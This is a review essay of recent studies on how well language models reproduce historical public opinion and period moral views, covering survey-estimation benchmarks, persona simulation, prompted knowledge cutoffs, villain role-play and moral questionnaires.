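*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gave six models survey questions, each with a country and a year, and asked them to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the year, such as France in 2010 and France in 2020. The 10,360 pairs drew on 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The subjects include religion, gender roles, abortion, politics and the environment.

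To compare two sets of answers, the team measured how far people would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to turn one set into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. For example, one question was whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh, with four answers from "very good" to "very bad". Counting from "very good", the cumulative shares after the first three answers were 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 per cent in 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 per cent in 2018. The gaps of 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points average 25.2 points, giving a distance of 0.252, which the team counts as a very strong shift. Comparing only the most common answer would have missed this shift, because it was "very bad" in both years, even though its share fell from 70.1 to 38.9 per cent.

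The table gives the share of pairs for which a model's estimates for both years came within 0.10 of the survey results. For the last column, the team took the estimate the model gave when no year was specified and used it for both dates.

| Real change in opinion | Estimates with the year named | One undated estimate used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 44–66% | 48–68% |
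| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 0% |

Ignoring the date matched the surveys better than using it, unless opinion had moved a long way. The comparison somewhat favours the undated estimates, because the team had kept only the three quarters of questions on which those estimates came closest to some survey year. But other results support the same conclusion. Where opinion had shifted at least moderately, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, and each estimate was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15 per cent.

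Among pairs with larger shifts in opinion, the models' estimates moved in the right direction on 94 per cent of those about family, compared with about half of those about democracy, social inequality and work. Naming the older year also reduced the error most for family questions, and noticeably for religion and moral attitudes. This may be because modern text discusses the loosening of sexual and family rules more often than changes in views on income differences. Even on family questions, the models came close in both years on only 40 per cent of the pairs with large shifts.

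Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten World Values Survey measures, among them the importance of religious faith and obedience in raising children, into a position on a two-axis map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They then followed 40 countries across the map from about 1999 to 2023 and compared each country's path with the one a model produced when told the country and the year.

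The models moved most countries in roughly the right direction but not far enough. For ten countries with a clear path, the typical model covered between 45 and 68 per cent of the real distance. A general tendency to portray every society as growing more secular and tolerant could produce this result, so the team tested whether models also placed the changes in the right years. They compared each model's steps with the real ones, both in their original order and shuffled between periods. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the real changes better with its steps in the original order under every version of the test.

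In six countries, public opinion had moved back towards an earlier position. The four models reproduced these reversals in four of 24 cases, where success required a sharp turn and at least half the real movement. For Zimbabwe, Claude's answers reversed direction almost exactly at the right moment but covered only 19 per cent of the distance. If models handle earlier periods in the same way, they may make each decade a little more traditional than the next, whatever people thought at the time.

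When a prompt names no year, models often give opinions that are a few years old. In Daryani and colleagues' study, undated answers best matched survey rounds that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the latest survey year made almost no difference, although the team did not run that comparison for earlier years. Saha and colleagues likewise found that undated estimates matched the newest survey in fewer than half of cases. A reverted answer may therefore reflect the morals of a few years ago.

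Both studies asked for a description, the first of the four requests that people make about past morals. Neither asked a model for an opinion on abortion as a Canadian of 1999, so neither shows whether answers in such a role would change with the year. There is some reason to expect these answers to be less accurate than descriptions. Saha and colleagues asked for percentages because earlier work had found that models estimate a group's opinions better this way than by answering repeatedly as its members. A persona prompt also adds no information about how opinions in 1999 and 2022 differed, so a model that hardly distinguishes the two years when asked directly would probably do no better in a role.

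### Simulated people who are too predictable

To learn how opinion was divided in 1850, one would have to simulate many Victorians and count their answers. Researchers have tried this with people today, for whom real answers exist. They give a model the age, sex, education and politics of each survey respondent, ask it the survey's questions, and compare how the simulated and real answers are divided.

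Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated answers from three models with real answers to three American surveys. Simulated members of a party were too alike, and the spread of their answers was 41 to 91 per cent of that among real members. Opinions on unrelated issues were also too strongly correlated, at 1.6 to 4.6 times the level among real respondents. For example, a real person's view on climate policy only weakly predicts their view on veterans' health care, but the link was far stronger among simulated people. Party membership accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

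GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the worst figures. It took only one of the surveys, and it answered all of a person's questions in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, these results give no evidence that stronger models avoid the problem.

Raising the randomness of the output, telling the model to avoid stereotypes or giving each persona a life story lowers the correlations by making each simulated person erratic. Real people mostly give the same answer when an interviewer comes back ten days later. On one of the models, personas treated this way reached only 33 to 59 per cent of that consistency. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona fixed quirks, such as little interest in politics, a strong attachment to tradition, or more liberal views on crime than the rest of the party. At equal consistency, this brought the correlations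 closer to the real ones than any rival method did. But they also adjusted the answers to match published percentages for each party, and no such figures exist for Whigs and Tories.

If the faults carry over to period roles, a hundred simulated officers of 1800 would all defend duelling and take the expected officer's line on flogging, the slave trade and Catholic emancipation. Readers would notice this caricature only by tallying the answers. The simulation would also leave out the men who interest historians most, such as an officer who fought duels and campaigned against the slave trade.

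Giving a model a detailed persona does not always help, even when the respondents are present-day people. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions with and without a description of the American respondent. The description brought no clear overall improvement. Results hardly changed for most questions, but they were much worse for a few questions and some under-represented groups. The two models tested, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small and by now old.

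Newer models do not necessarily do better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, ran 47 models on a questionnaire about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had filled in. The newest release imitated the employees worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and better in none, counting only differences larger than chance would explain. A statistical model fitted to real employees' profiles, with eleven facts about each person, predicted an individual's answers only 1.0 per cent better than the general pattern of answers did. Age, rank and sector were therefore of very little use in predicting what somebody thought. Although the questionnaire contains no moral questions, a prompt that specifies "an officer of 1800" may likewise leave most of the man's opinions open, so that the model has to fill them in.

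### Twelve moral questions from old polls

*Time Machine Experiments*, from September 2026, comes closest to testing a period voice against polls on moral questions. The researchers, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, wanted moral questions on which a voice from about 1930 and a present-day model would differ. They used talkie, a model trained only on old text, for the old voice and GPT-5.5 for the modern one.

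They began with about 420 candidate questions, mostly from Gallup's archive, and 44 more from the GSS. They threw out questions that could not be separated from later events, and any that asked for a fact or a prediction instead of a judgement. A question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, for example, measures what people know about medicine. They also kept moral words out of the wording that participants would see, so a 1969 question on whether sex before marriage is wrong became a sentence that names only the act. Forty-one questions survived, and the team used eight from Gallup and four from the GSS. They cover:

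- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- marriage between people of different races
- same-sex relations and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- capital punishment, euthanasia, hitting a child who misbehaves, and police permits for guns

Talkie is better at continuing text than at following instructions, so the team turned poll questions into unfinished sentences. The 1936 question about married women became a sentence about a wife who takes a paying job although her husband can already support them, and it stops just before the judgement. Small changes in wording affected the completions. With one version of this sentence, talkie kept supplying a verb where the team wanted a judgement. In the abortion item, it continued the sentence as if "end a pregnancy" meant giving birth until the team added "deliberately".

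Each model first completed the sentence with a one-word verdict, then gave a reason in at most twelve words. The team repeated this 25 times for every item and generally took the more frequent side as the model's stance. Talkie's answer on hitting a child who misbehaves was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". Its answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", and the reason it gave was that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

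Histories of the period usually give Gallup's 1936 result as 82 per cent against married women's paid work and 18 per cent in favour. A model with a faithful stance should therefore usually disapprove, and one that also reproduced the spread of opinion would approve in nearly one answer out of five. *Time Machine Experiments* reports only whether talkie's usual verdict matches the poll's majority, so it does not show whether the model reproduces that spread.

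On that measure, talkie agreed with the old poll on five of the eight Gallup questions. This is weak evidence of fidelity, since tossing a coin for each question would match five or more about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers note that the abortion poll, from 1962, asked about a particular case, whereas their own sentence is general. Without that question, talkie agreed on five of seven, which coin tosses would equal or beat about 23 per cent of the time.

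The mismatches may not be errors in talkie's answers, because some of the polls date from the 1960s, a generation after its training text ends, and opinion may have changed in between. In the appendix, the researchers explain the late dates by stating that no survey from the 1930s exists for these topics. That cannot be right for married women's work or contraception, because they date the poll questions on both to 1936. They conclude that agreement with the polls is evidence about the model's voice, not a test of whether it matches the opinion of its own time.

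The paper also labels the Gallup questions "Gallup World Poll" and cites a 2010 book chapter on that survey. This appears to be a mistake, because the Gallup World Poll is an international survey that began in 2005 and the questions date from 1936 to 1969. They belong to Gallup's older series of US polls, so their results describe Americans, whereas talkie learned from English-language text in general.

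Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions, but the choice of questions favoured a high count. For the GSS questions, the team ranked the candidates by how far opinion had moved over the years and kept those with the largest shifts. They say the twelve are a sample of contested positions and do not represent moral questions in general.

In 94 of its 300 answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, so the team restricted its first reply to one side or the other. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore rest on verdicts that GPT-5.5 would not have given without the restriction. These 94 answers are evasion, but the team had not told GPT-5.5 to answer as an American of 1930. The study therefore does not test persona prompting, and the model's answers cannot count as reversion. It would be easy to add that condition, using the same twelve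 sentences and polls, and see which side GPT-5.5 takes and how often it still declines to take one.

### How an old voice changes beliefs about the past

The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call the belief that people used to be more moral the "illusion of moral decline." In surveys, people's ratings of the morality around them have stayed fairly level over the decades, which is evidence against the belief. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion arises because people hear mostly bad news about their contemporaries and because bad memories fade faster than others. *Time Machine Experiments* is mainly about whether talking to talkie weakens people's illusion.

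The researchers recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and assigned 121 at random to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Each participant chatted briefly with the model, then tried to predict its verdict and reason on four of the twelve moral questions, with feedback after each attempt, and finished with a free conversation. The median session lasted 22 minutes. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people value "being kind, honest, nice, and good", both today and about 100 years ago. The perceived-decline score is

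D = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

so somebody who gives today 4 and the past 6 has a score of −2. A score below zero means a belief in decline, and zero means that the two periods seem equally good.

| Group | Average D before | Average D after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Talked to GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.08 |

(The second change is 0.08 rather than 0.07 because of rounding.) The average changes in the two groups differ by 0.79 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), or a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.56). Opinion of the present barely changed in either group, but participants who had encountered talkie lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66.

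A more direct question gave a similar result. The share of participants who said that people value morality less today than 100 years ago fell from 61.2 to 40.5 per cent in the talkie group and from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent in the GPT-5.5 group. Participants in the talkie group said that talkie had changed how they saw the past, but they were hardly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say they had reconsidered their own values.

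The experiment cannot show that talkie's old outlook caused the change. The researchers acknowledge that the two models also differ in size, training, style, ability and predictability, and that one group knew it was talking to a historical model while the other had no such label to react to. They measured beliefs only minutes after the conversation. For a stricter comparison, they recommend using an existing modern model of the same size and design as talkie.

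The topics participants chose may matter just as much. Many asked talkie whether women were equal to men, whether races were equal and whether homosexuality was permitted, but the outcome measure concerns kindness and honesty. Somebody shocked by an answer about race may well have given the whole period lower ratings, including for how people treated their neighbours. Ratings of people 20 years ago fit this reading, because they also fell further in the talkie group, although talkie contains no text from those years. The researchers suggest that a lower opinion of 1930 lowers ratings of the years between then and now. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about.

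A score near zero does not mean that participants had become better informed. No poll from the 1920s records how much people valued kindness, and the researchers warn that their model does not establish what people of its time believed. The model's verdicts had matched the old majority on only five of eight questions, and participants could not know which five. A short conversation with such a model can evidently change what people believe about the past, whether or not the model is accurate.

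## Role-play experiments on later knowledge and unmodern values

A model that answers as someone from 1800 has to leave out everything that happened afterwards. It also has to express opinions that its developers may have trained it to avoid. Researchers have mostly studied these two demands separately. To test whether models leave out later knowledge, they have used dates and characters much like those of a period role, but to test values they have relied largely on fictional villains and present-day personas.

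### Telling a model that its memory ends

A prompted knowledge cutoff is an instruction to answer without using anything from after a given date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* because of a problem in forecasting. If a model has already read what share prices did in 2015, predicting them correctly doesn't show that it can forecast. A prompt that made the model ignore everything after 2010 would make the test fair.

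The team told each model that its memory ended on 31 December of a certain year and that it must ignore anything later, even if it seemed obvious. They then asked three kinds of question. The 675 factual questions have answers that changed at a known date. For example, a model with a cutoff of 1956 should say that women may not compete in Olympic shooting events. Another 303 questions ask what a word means. A model with a cutoff around 2010 should say that "TikTok" means the sound of a clock. The remaining 689, which the team calls counterfactual, ask about something that a later event altered, without mentioning that event. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

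GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B averaged about 82.5 per cent success on the factual questions, 70.0 per cent on word meanings and 19.2 per cent on the counterfactual questions. The figure for word meanings is generous, since a definition passed if it was closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition was, even if it didn't match it.

Models probably score low on counterfactual questions because the questions don't mention the later events that affect the answers. A question about women in Olympic shooting brings up a rule and the date it changed, which the model can compare with the cutoff. A question about the Tokyo Games brings up "2021", but that date depends on the pandemic, which came after the cutoff. The model has to make that connection without a cue. Models trained to reason at length before answering did this much more often. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1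 succeeded on 72.3 per cent of the counterfactual questions and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8 per cent, against 15.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

A better prompt also helps. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff in one short sentence, recall a few relevant facts with their years in another, and then answer. GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the counterfactual questions rose from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Telling it to "think step by step" cut the share to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because writing out its reasoning brought up the later events. The same instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering anyway.

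The absolute figures are uncertain. Both teams also counted how often a model changed its answer when given the cutoff. By that measure, GPT-4o with the same prompt succeeded on 14.4 per cent of the counterfactual questions in Gao's study and 56.7 per cent in Asai's. Asai and colleagues had dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, but it isn't clear that this explains the fourfold difference.

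They also built a test that reached further back, using 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each event had ever occurred, with the cutoff set anywhere from the year of the event to nine years before it. The model could correctly date every event. It correctly answered "no" 72.0 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 89.5 per cent with the two recall sentences. The right answer was always "no", so a prompt that merely made the model more likely to say "no" would also have scored well.

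### Shakespeare's smartphone

A model can represent that Shakespeare never saw a smartphone and still answer as if he owned one. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge separately from its use in role-play. Its 40 characters come from five cultural regions, and half are historical, including Queen Victoria, Confucius and King Sejong of Korea. A model playing a historical character first answered a yes-or-no question about a modern thing, such as "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In a separate conversation, it answered a multiple-choice question that assumed the character was familiar with that thing, such as what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies. The correct choice was "I cannot answer that question".

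The team asked about modern people and fictional characters in the same way. For example, a model playing Shakespeare had to say whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then who taught her to play. The table shows the "compliance gap", the share of cases in which a model correctly said the character it was playing did not know something but then failed to decline the question about it.

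| Model | Gap on modern things | Gap on modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2% | 30.1% |

Han and colleagues conclude that models mostly recognise the limits of a character's knowledge but fail to keep to them. For the two newest models, this is true only of the questions about people. GPT-5.5 almost never accepted the premise that Shakespeare had a smartphone, yet it failed to decline nearly nine in ten of the questions about people the character could not have known. Giving Shakespeare himself a phone is absurd enough to act as a warning, whereas "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" is an ordinary quiz question apart from being put to Shakespeare. The wording of the correct option may also have contributed,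 because "I cannot answer that question" sounds more like a chatbot declining a request than a man who has never heard of Beth Harmon.

The models were seldom guessing. When GPT-5.5 had denied knowing someone and then picked the true fact about them, the team asked it the same question again, this time having it play that person, and it answered correctly in 98.3 per cent of cases.

On the questions about people, GPT-4o declined 80.6 per cent of the time when it had just said in the same conversation that the character did not know the person, compared with 10.4 per cent when the two questions were asked in separate conversations. The team warns that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous "no". The effect nonetheless resembles the gain that Asai's team got from having a model restate its cutoff, and any chatbot user can apply the same method.

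### When the outcome decides the verdict

When a model plays a Victorian, hindsight is a bigger problem for moral questions than for questions about smartphones, which few people will ask. People often judge a war or a policy differently once they know how it turned out.

Suppose a student asks a model to answer as a British shopkeeper in October 1938 and say whether the prime minister was right to sign the Munich agreement, which let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. The shopkeeper could have been grateful for peace or ashamed of what Britain had conceded, but he could not have called the agreement a failure on the grounds that war broke out in September 1939. The question doesn't mention that war, so it resembles the question about the Tokyo Olympics, on which prompted cutoffs did worst. Similarly, to answer as an American doctor of 1925 who favours compulsory sterilisation, a model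 has to set aside what the Nazi government did with the idea from 1933 onwards, even though the question doesn't mention it.

A model that condemns Munich in the shopkeeper's voice may only have used present-day knowledge, though it can look as if it has reverted to present-day values. Many people today also believe that peace justifies a painful concession. The stance is the same in either case, so a researcher would have to look at the model's reasons to tell which error it made.

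So far this is an inference from questions about facts, since neither team working on cutoffs asked for a moral judgment. Han's team also left out characters associated with violence, extremism or politically sensitive matters, which excludes most of the people whose morals a history student would want to hear. The recall method would be simple to adapt by having a model first state what the shopkeeper knew about Germany in October 1938 and then give his opinion.

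Hindsight also explains only some moral differences. The officer and the clergyman who disagreed about duelling in 1800 both knew that duels could kill, and their disagreement didn't depend on facts learned later. A model playing the officer could therefore use no knowledge from after its cutoff and still express the values of 2026.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which current models answer questions about slavery, women's rights, punishment or religion as people of a named period, and researchers score which side they take. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues ask models to speak as people of a period but give a single score for overall fit. The modern model in *Time Machine Experiments* was not playing a person from the past. Most of what researchers know about how well chat models voice values that clash with their training comes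 from studies that use fiction.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 characters from well-known stories. One of the 18, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test includes 200 from each. Every prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, described the character and set the scene. In one scene, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* has to decide whether to confess to save an innocent man from being convicted in his place. In another, Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, faces a hungry crowd.

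A language model then read each performance, listed every departure from the character's traits and gave it between 1 and 5 penalty points according to how serious it was. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total of the penalty points, Dₘ the largest single penalty and T the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and makes one serious slip (4 points) and one trivial one (1 point) gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.0. The last term is there because a longer part offers more chances to go wrong.

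| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so selfishness is enough to cause it and outright malice adds little. Neither changing the prompt from third person to first nor letting the models reason before responding changed the pattern.

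Among the villains' bad traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the heaviest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52 points, compared with 3.33 for cruelty. Models seem to portray open nastiness better than concealed nastiness. The villain they played best was Monsieur Bamatabois, the idle gentleman who torments Fantine in *Les Misérables*, with an average penalty of 0.28. But when Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel, it turned their battle of wits into a shouting match.

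Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output. They argue that rewarding models for honesty and helpfulness suppresses deceit and selfishness even in role-play. As support, they note that Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked near the top as general chatbots but between tenth and sixteenth at playing villains.

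Some of the team's own figures fit this explanation badly. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest at playing villains, below every Claude model. Loyal villains drew an average penalty of 3.74, more than deceitful or hypocritical ones, and loyal heroes drew 3.43, more than cruel villains. Only 23 of the characters were loyal villains, but 110 were loyal heroes, and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Scheming may simply be hard to write, because the author has to keep track of what each character knows and wants the other to believe. The team did not compare the models with human writers or with base models, which have had no safety training, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the fall safety training causes. The models are also a year old.

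### A decent person with an objectionable opinion

An ordinary person of 1850 may be kind to his children and honest with his customers, and he thinks himself decent. In the villain benchmark, he would probably count as flawed but good, or even as a moral paragon, and models did best with those two types of character. The results for villains therefore can't be assumed to apply to him.

An English tradesman in 1850 should be easier to play in one respect, because he isn't deceiving anyone about his opinions and the part needs none of the three traits that models handled worst. But he is harder to play in another. Joffrey's prompt describes him as cruel, and the model only has to act on that description. Given only "An English tradesman in 1850", the model has to supply an opinion that readers now find objectionable without being told to, and express it as if it were obvious.

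English law in 1850 gave a married woman's wages to her husband. Three constructed answers show what a tradesman might say if someone asked him whether his wife should keep what she earns. The first is a villain's:

> What she earns is mine, and she will feel the back of my hand if she hides a penny of it.

The second treats the same opinion as common sense:

> I hardly see what she would do with a purse of her own. It all goes on the same rent and the same children, and if there are debts it is me they come to.

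And the third is a reversion:

> She did the work, so the money ought to be hers.

The villain's answer is the kind of caricature Underwood's team noticed in period dialogue. A model that has learned to associate objectionable opinions with wicked people may well produce it. A student would learn more from the second answer, which shows how a man who meant no harm could find the law reasonable.

Models also have trouble recognising opposition that sounds decent. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) compares labels that people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to speeches in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In one of these speeches, from 1912, Hugh Law argued that he and his colleagues had been elected to win Home Rule for Ireland, not to settle women's suffrage. He saw no great demand for the vote among Irish women, but promised that when they asked for it, "I will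 not deny it". The human annotators labelled him as opposed and took the friendly remarks as appeasement. Claude labelled him as both for and against.

The researchers chose this single case because it was interesting, and Claude's reading isn't absurd, since Law may have meant his promise. But the speech shows how considerate an argument against votes for women could sound, and a model playing an opponent of women's suffrage would need to produce something like it. It also points to a risk for researchers who use a model as a judge, because a model that associates opposition with hostility may mark down the more faithful answer.

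### How far a persona moves moral answers

Another way to look for fixed values is to give a model many personas and see whether its answers to a moral questionnaire change. Researchers usually use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people. Its 30 questions cover harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, gave seven models this questionnaire and another on personal values, assigning each model 200 personas with randomly drawn ages, sexes, occupations, religions, countries and other details. For a typical question, about 60 per cent of a model's answers were the same option out of six, and for some questions more than 95 per cent were. Answers about harm and fairness varied least. Over 90 per cent of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed that hurting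 a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Only about half of the answers strongly endorsed teaching all children to respect authority.

When the team repeated the exercise with fresh sets of personas, a model's results correlated at around 0.99 across the sets. This is weak evidence that personas have no effect, because two large random samples of real people would also give very similar averages. The crowding of answers on one option is better evidence, although many real people would also condemn cruelty to animals. If the pattern still held, it would be a problem for period roles. Bull-baiting was legal in England until 1835, so a model that condemns cruelty to animals in nearly every role would misrepresent many people of 1800. However, all seven models are now obsolete, so the result is of historical interest.

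*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, November 2025), a larger study, found more movement. It gave 15 models 100 personas each and asked every question ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. Ratings ran from 0 to 5, and the study used them to calculate two measures.

Moral robustness concerns repetition. If one persona answers one question ten times, the ratings have some standard deviation. Averaging that over all personas and questions gives σ̄, and robustness is

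R = 1 / σ̄

so a high R means that the same persona keeps giving the same rating. Moral susceptibility concerns the differences between personas. For each question q, the team took each persona's average rating and worked out the standard deviation of those averages across the 100 personas, τ_q. Susceptibility is its mean over the 30 questions:

S = (1/30) Σ τ_q

If every persona gave the same answers, S would be zero.

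Robustness (R) varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an R of about 108, which means that its repeated ratings typically differed by less than a hundredth of a point. DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 had an R of about 3.3, so their ratings typically differed by about a third of a point. Susceptibility varied far less, from about 0.66 to 1.04, which means that changing the persona moved a typical answer by between two thirds of a point and one point on a six-option scale. The two measures were unrelated, so a model that gave nearly identical ratings within a role could still change its answers considerably between roles.

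The personas may explain part of the contrast with Lee's results. Costa's team used written descriptions of people, whereas Lee's team used lists of demographic facts. Such facts predict a person's opinions poorly, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in their study of Lithuanian employees. "An officer of 1800" is also a fairly bare label, and a user who adds what the man reads and whom he admires may get a larger shift.

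Neither measure shows whether an answer is right. A persona can move a model one point towards authority when real people of that type would have moved three points towards it, or away from it, and S would be the same. A high R is also not clearly desirable in historical work, where the spread of opinion matters too.

A persona may most readily change the arguments a model gives. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Simmons in which models told to speak as liberals or conservatives justified their answers in the moral terms that psychologists associate with each group. The essay also warns against mistaking such vocabulary for the experience of the people concerned. A model asked to answer as someone from 1850 could go wrong in the same way, talking of Providence and duty while still siding with present-day moral views.

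### Softened facts and softened people

Models also tend to soften the past when they describe it. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, asked five models about 500 contested events from roughly the last century. Under neutral prompts, most answers stayed close to the factual account. Those that didn't rarely contained outright falsehoods. Most often they left out or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Answers of this kind made up 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's faulty answers.

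The models wrote these descriptions without being asked to play a part. In a period role, the same tendency would produce a planter who regrets the hardships of plantation life but never mentions a whip. A reader might find him plausible, since a real planter had his own reasons for leaving out the whip. A historian can learn something from a planter's euphemism, but only if it came from the planter rather than the model.

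A richer life story for the speaker may make this worse if the model writes it. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) measured the tone of personas that models had written for simulated present-day respondents. The more detail a model added, the more positive the persona became, with frequent use of "love", "proud", "family" and "community". A chatbot asked to invent a Victorian mill-owner and then answer as him may likewise make him too admirable. Details from a real diary or obituary would be a safer start.

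### Is safety training the cause?

Safety training is the most popular explanation for reversion. Grigorian and Yaghoobian put the case strongly, arguing that a Victorian model without the era's racial and imperial assumptions may be ethically unobjectionable but is useless for studying where those assumptions came from. *ANIMASK* found that chat models played fictional characters too cautiously, which is also consistent with this explanation.

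In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's own model, trained on Victorian text, the word "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire". In the modern model they compare it with, "progress" is close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The modern model is based on BERT, an older design that learns by filling in missing words. It has no safety training, so its association of progress with machines comes from the text it was trained on.

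A rival explanation is that models revert to modern values because of their training data. Underwood and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model trained in the present might import modern norms into the past however carefully anyone prompts or tunes it. A chat model's training data includes an enormous amount of recent writing that treats slavery as an atrocity and votes for women as a matter of course, as well as many modern novels in which sympathetic characters in 1850 already agree. If this explanation is right, a model would revert even if its developer had never considered safety.

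Costa and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. A model's family (Claude, GPT, Gemini and so on) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness, on a logarithmic scale, and size had no visible effect. They infer that post-training determines robustness, or how consistently a model repeats its answers. Susceptibility, the extent to which a persona changes a model's moral judgments, showed no statistically clear link with family. They therefore attribute it mainly to pretraining, in which all the models learn from similar kinds of text.

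This is suggestive at best. Model families differ in training text and design as well as in post-training, and Costa's team tested only finished chat models. With 15 models in six families, they could easily have missed a real link between family and susceptibility. Family accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in their sample, a result that chance could have produced about one time in seven.

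Besides safety, post-training teaches a model to be agreeable, to give both sides and to avoid insulting anyone. Any of these habits could make a role-played Victorian express modern values, even without a rule against racism or cruelty. An evasive answer about duelling looks like a result of this training, but a confident modern answer could just as easily come from the pretraining text.

Testing a base model and the chat model made from it on the same moral questions would help to show whether modern answers come from pretraining data or from post-training. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which examined how far American values persist in Chinese models, used prompts that could be adapted for this test. They give the model a one-line role, such as "You are a Chinese national", and have it rate an action from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A researcher could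 change the role to "You are an English shopkeeper in 1850" and ask about flogging, divorce or a wife's wages. For the base model, the questions would have to be rewritten as unfinished sentences like those that talkie completed. If the base model answered as the shopkeeper might have and the chat model did not, post-training would be the likely cause, and fine-tuning on a small set of period texts might undo much of its effect. If both gave modern answers, the cause would be the pretraining data, and loosening a developer's safety rules would not produce the shopkeeper's answers.

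## Expert judgement of simulated thinkers and doctrines

An imitation of a Stoic or a Kantian is easier to check than an imitation of an English shopkeeper of 1850. Each doctrine has canonical texts that state its principles and argue for them, and specialists who know those texts can say whether an answer fits. The shopkeeper never set out his morals as a system, so anyone judging an imitation of him has to piece his views together from what other people wrote. An era's common morality is a looser mixture of the custom, law, religion and habit by which most people judged one another, and much of it went unwritten because people already knew it.

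### Aristotle on slavery

A thinker's views can differ from those of his era even on slavery, which most Greeks of Aristotle's time took for granted. In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle calls a slave a living tool and argues that some people are slaves by nature. He claims that they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, so it is just and good for them to have a master. He partly agrees with opponents who held that slavery rests only on law and force, because war can enslave people who are not slaves by nature.

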